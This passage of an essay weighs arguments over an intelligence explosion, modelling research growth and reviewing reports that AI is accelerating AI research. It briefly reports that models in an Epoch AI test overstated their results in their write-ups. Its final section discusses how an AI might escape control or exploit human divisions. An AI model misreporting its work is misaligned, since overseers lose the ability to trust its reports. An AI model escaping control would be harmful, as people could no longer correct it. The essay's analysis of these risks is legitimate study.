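|---|---|
| People build a machine that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. | The machine meets the best-expert reading. |
| Designing machines is one of those activities. | The machine is a better designer than any one person. |
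| The machine can design better machines than people can. | The machine outperforms the groups that design machines now. |
| Better machines design still better ones, and human intelligence falls far behind. | The gains don't shrink too quickly from one round to the next. |

Good infers, without argument, that a machine better than every individual designer would also be better than all human designers working together. This would follow if each machine had a single designer, but a leading AI model is the work of hundreds of researchers and of the companies that make its chips. An AI slightly better than the best of them at every part of the job would amount to one excellent extra colleague. It would have to get more done than the whole group, whether by working faster, running in many copies or doing better work.

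In another respect, Good asks for more than his conclusion needs. An AI could be very bad at law, poetry and nursing and still design AI, so it need not meet even the individual reading. It only has to meet the organised-group reading for one field, AI design. Epoch AI has tried to list what people in that field do, and its list has over sixty tasks in six categories, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it.

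AI can also speed the group up without outperforming it, by taking over part of the work. In its May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI fully automates the research.

The derivation claim therefore matters less for growth than one might expect. Even if no AI could out-think the best researcher it had learned from, a company could run 100,000 copies of an AI as good as that researcher, and its research would probably go much faster. Each copy's ability would still be limited, and the copies might reach that limit sooner because there were so many.

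### Chollet's argument from civilisation

In his essay against the intelligence explosion, Chollet argues that human intelligence is mostly outside our heads, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken a language of perhaps 5,000 words, never learned to read, and faced few problems that challenged them. Chollet concludes that an AI with a superhuman brain would likewise be one component of a much larger system, and that the other components would hold it back. This argument, which MIRI quotes at length, is better than the essay's best-known claim, that no mind can design a greater one.

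That larger system already improves itself, as when factory robots make better factory robots, but Chollet sees steady progress rather than an explosion. He judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before, and that mathematics was moving no faster in 2017 than in 1920. He expects AI to join this process without changing its pace, because he doesn't think a lack of intelligence ever held back the design of AI.

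Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote MIRI's reply, agrees that civilisation is full of such feedback loops but points out that some feedback loops, such as the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb, run far faster than others. He imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have only ordinary computers. If thinking speed were not a bottleneck, AI would advance no faster than before, which he finds very hard to believe. He guesses that progress would be about 50 times as fast. If today's researchers instead got processors a thousand times as fast, he would expect progress to be at most five times as fast.

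Yudkowsky also cites the growth of world output against Chollet's claim that progress is linear. This is a weak reply, because 3 per cent annual growth is exponential and nobody would call it an explosion. He is more persuasive against the assumption that a single system can't get much further on a problem than civilisation has. AlphaGo Zero disproved that for Go, though Go is an easy case because a program can practise it without anything from the outside world.

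Chollet's example of mathematics no longer holds up well, because the AI proofs of late 2026 changed the pace of the field even though its journals, universities and libraries stayed the same.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with part of Chollet's essay. He notes that individuals who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone, and he mentions the sad life of the prodigy William James Sidis. But he thinks scientific progress has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make more progress. He also accepts that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were larger and faster than ours. He expects progress to come instead from people continuing to build better tools, though, and he sees little use in thinking of those tools as a new species.

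### Reasons to expect growth to slow

The philosopher David Thorstad grants that AI may reach roughly human intelligence, but in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) he argues that nobody has given good evidence that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. Rapid growth often levels off. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and under a famous 1960 model, it would become infinite in 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

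One reason for levelling off is that researchers make the easy discoveries first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of computer chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad stresses that this difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so it will affect artificial researchers as well as human ones.

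But the chip figures also suggest that harder ideas slow growth only if research effort fails to keep up. Chips kept improving at the same rate throughout that period because companies increased their research effort to make up for the lost productivity. That increase took four decades with human engineers, whereas a developer with enough hardware could increase the number of AI researchers eighteenfold as soon as it had the first good one.

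Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings. Whether gains look linear depends partly on the scale. Chess ratings are built so that a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1 and a lead of 800 points about 100 to 1. A rating that rises linearly therefore means exponentially improving odds against a fixed opponent. There is no agreed scale for the ability to design AI, so we can't say whether gains in it have been linear.

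Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, doubts that machines designing machines would be much of a change, since people already design each generation of tools with the previous one. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who points out that faster chips let Intel run better simulations, which help it design faster chips. But Intel's growth slowed as the company got larger, and so did Google's. Vinding adds that if a million times as many agents were writing software, progress would soon depend on hardware and energy instead. He thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can.

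The Intel example offers limited reassurance, because Intel still needed people and couldn't double their number with every new chip. If AI takes over their work, that limit disappears. The remaining limits, such as the time needed to build chip factories and power stations, would constrain a long period of growth more than a short one that relied on better software for existing chips. Thorstad similarly concedes that diminishing returns may be no great threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. That might be far enough for AI to overtake the people who build it.

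### A simple model of research

A formula makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given chip. Let R be the number of effective researchers, human or artificial, adjusted for skill and speed. Then the growth rate of A is

g = c · R^λ / A^β

where c is a constant. The power λ is below one because researchers duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way. The power β says how much harder ideas become to find as the software improves. Bostrom has a similar fraction in *Superintelligence*, with design effort on top and the difficulty of further improvement underneath.

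Suppose AI raises the number of effective researchers a hundredfold and λ is 0.5. Software at first improves ten times as fast, since 100^0.5 = 10. If β is 1 and R stays at its new level, the growth rate falls as A rises and returns to its original value once A has grown tenfold, so AI would have produced a large one-off gain but not an explosion.

An explosion requires R to keep growing. If the researchers are AI programs running on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of researchers the chips can run. R then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). The table shows how long successive doublings of A would take if the first took a year and λ were 0.5.

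| β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 months | 10 months | 8.5 months | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |

With β at 0.25, each doubling comes faster than the last, and the formula gives infinite growth after a little over six years. That is impossible, so some physical limit would have to slow growth before then. With β at 1, the same feedback loop exists, but the doublings slow down. The doublings speed up only if λ is larger than β, and the formula has no term for whether a machine is smarter than all of humanity.

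Nobody knows these powers precisely. Ho and Whitfill, researchers at Epoch AI, ask how much faster AI would progress if a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, all worked on it. If those AIs multiplied the effective research effort a thousandfold, the initial speed-up would be about 4-fold with λ at 0.2, 32-fold at 0.5 and 250-fold at 0.8. The researchers think the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve that data.

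### What a fixed supply of computing power would do

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Suppose the supply is fixed, experiments take up half the time of every project, and the hundredfold rise in researchers makes the other half go ten times as fast. A project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, so research is about 1.8 times as fast rather than ten. Even an unlimited number of researchers could at most double its speed. Thorstad gives a milder case in which only nine-tenths of the steps can speed up, which limits the overall gain to tenfold.

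These calculations assume that researchers can't economise on experiments, but they might run smaller ones, choose them better or learn more from each. A model that allows for this makes the growth rate proportional to R^λ · K^κ, where K is the computing power available for experiments. If K is fixed, a hundredfold rise in R still gives a tenfold speed-up at λ = 0.5, and the speed-up has no ceiling as R grows. Yudkowsky's guesses fit this model. His 50-fold gain from a thousandfold increase in thinking speed implies a λ of about 0.57, and his gain of at most fivefold from faster processors implies a κ of at most 0.23.

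AI researchers also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Suppose a laboratory gave them half of its experimental computing power. In the model without a strict bottleneck, with κ at 0.23, losing that computing power would reduce the laboratory's research speed by about 15 per cent. With a strict bottleneck, the laboratory could run only half as many experiments, and its research might slow down overall despite the added researchers.

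Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applies this reasoning to programming. If work other than coding took up half of researchers' time and were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could at most double the code they produced. A larger increase would be evidence that the bottleneck is not strict, unless much of the extra code was useless. Kwa says others at METR disagree with his modelling.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

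METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 examining internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and published its findings on 5 November. Its best estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It also reports that METR attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate is also very uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

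Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own work. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that in informal polls, staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. In the simple model, 12 times the effort at λ = 0.5 would make research about 3.5 times as fast. That is above METR's range, though the poll was about the newest model and METR's estimate covers a whole year. Either people overrate the help they get, or λ is well below 0.5, or something other than staff effort limits the speed of research. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence.

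METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data and computing power, and saw no sign of any that would stop progress within 12 months. But its view of them changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in the result. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the report's warning that this leaves a significant risk of still faster acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.)

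There are good reasons for caution about the estimate. The index behind it favours tasks that are easy to check, and growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that explaining what drives the speed-up would give competitors a road map (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

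By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant overall acceleration of the laboratory's AI research. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI writes more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, but about 88 per cent of changes still need human correction. The share of changes that staff delegate entirely to an agent rose from 7.5 per cent in April to 11.9 per cent in September. People still choose the research directions, design the experiments and work out what has gone wrong in training.

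Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's figures are closer than they appear in the headlines. Google DeepMind's index, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April, up from 0.091 before. That is 1.3 times as fast, the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could be chance, but the data don't rule out a modest speed-up. The report attributes the Argon model's particularly good score to more investment and computing power.

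At the end of November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement had helped the lab release better models faster, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He gave no figure for its effect, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026). Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* reports that he also credited decisions made six or seven months earlier. His remark may reflect models released after the October report, but without a figure it can't outweigh a measurement.

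### Evidence from agents working alone

All of this concerns AI that assists people. Agents that do research by themselves have done worse in tests. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent built on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as conference reviewers would.

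The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Each agent gave up its most ambitious aim within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. When automated reviewers found flaws in the research design, the agents added caveats to their findings instead of changing the design. They also left more than half of the budget for running the model unspent. A repeat of one test using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

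Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Anthropic's unreleased models may also be considerably better than Opus 4.8. But *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a test that Epoch AI published in October, supports the same conclusion. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups.

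In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) find a similar division across 1,250 papers. AI improves itself most where a reliable verifier exists, as the limits of self-training would suggest, and people still decide which problems are worth working on. The survey covers only published research, so it misses any work the companies keep private.

These results are compatible with METR's. An assistant that writes code and runs experiments can double a laboratory's pace while human researchers choose what to try. If AI never learned to make that choice well, it would become the strict bottleneck, and further gains in engineering would add less and less. If AI did learn, R would no longer depend on the number of human researchers, and the model's feedback loop could take full effect.

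Forecasts of when that might happen range from months to decades. The firm Gladstone AI interviewed staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for an October report, and they expected full recursive self-improvement within 3 to 12 months. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

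### Whether danger requires surpassing humanity

I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, but only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People could count on controlling a machine less capable than all of them together only if they acted together, and an opponent can exploit their divisions. Hernán Cortés captured the Aztec capital in 1521 with about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of the Aztecs' local enemies.

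An AI can also do great harm without defeating anyone. Barak, who is sceptical of much talk about superintelligence, says he is "with the alarmists" about deploying technology whose behaviour people cannot predict. A system that runs part of a power grid could cause a disaster through a simple error, and a malicious person could do harm with an AI that is expert in only one dangerous subject. Neither case requires an AI to meet even the individual reading.

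Defenders have AI too, and may have more of it. Vinding argues that a technologically advanced society is harder to take over, because an attacker has more technology to master, its opponents are more capable, and people know more about the risks. Others conclude the opposite, because better tools also let the most intelligent party do more with its advantage.

Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on the kind of attack. Defence is often a conjunctive task, in which every part has to hold. If 100 hospitals each have an independent 99 per cent chance of withstanding a cyberattack, the probability that all of them do is only 37 per cent. AI that finds and repairs weaknesses could improve those odds a great deal, and hospitals can restore lost data from backups, whereas nobody can recall an engineered virus once it has spread.

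Defensive AI also has to be reliable when it is needed, and copies of the model causing the harm, or closely related models, may share its faults.
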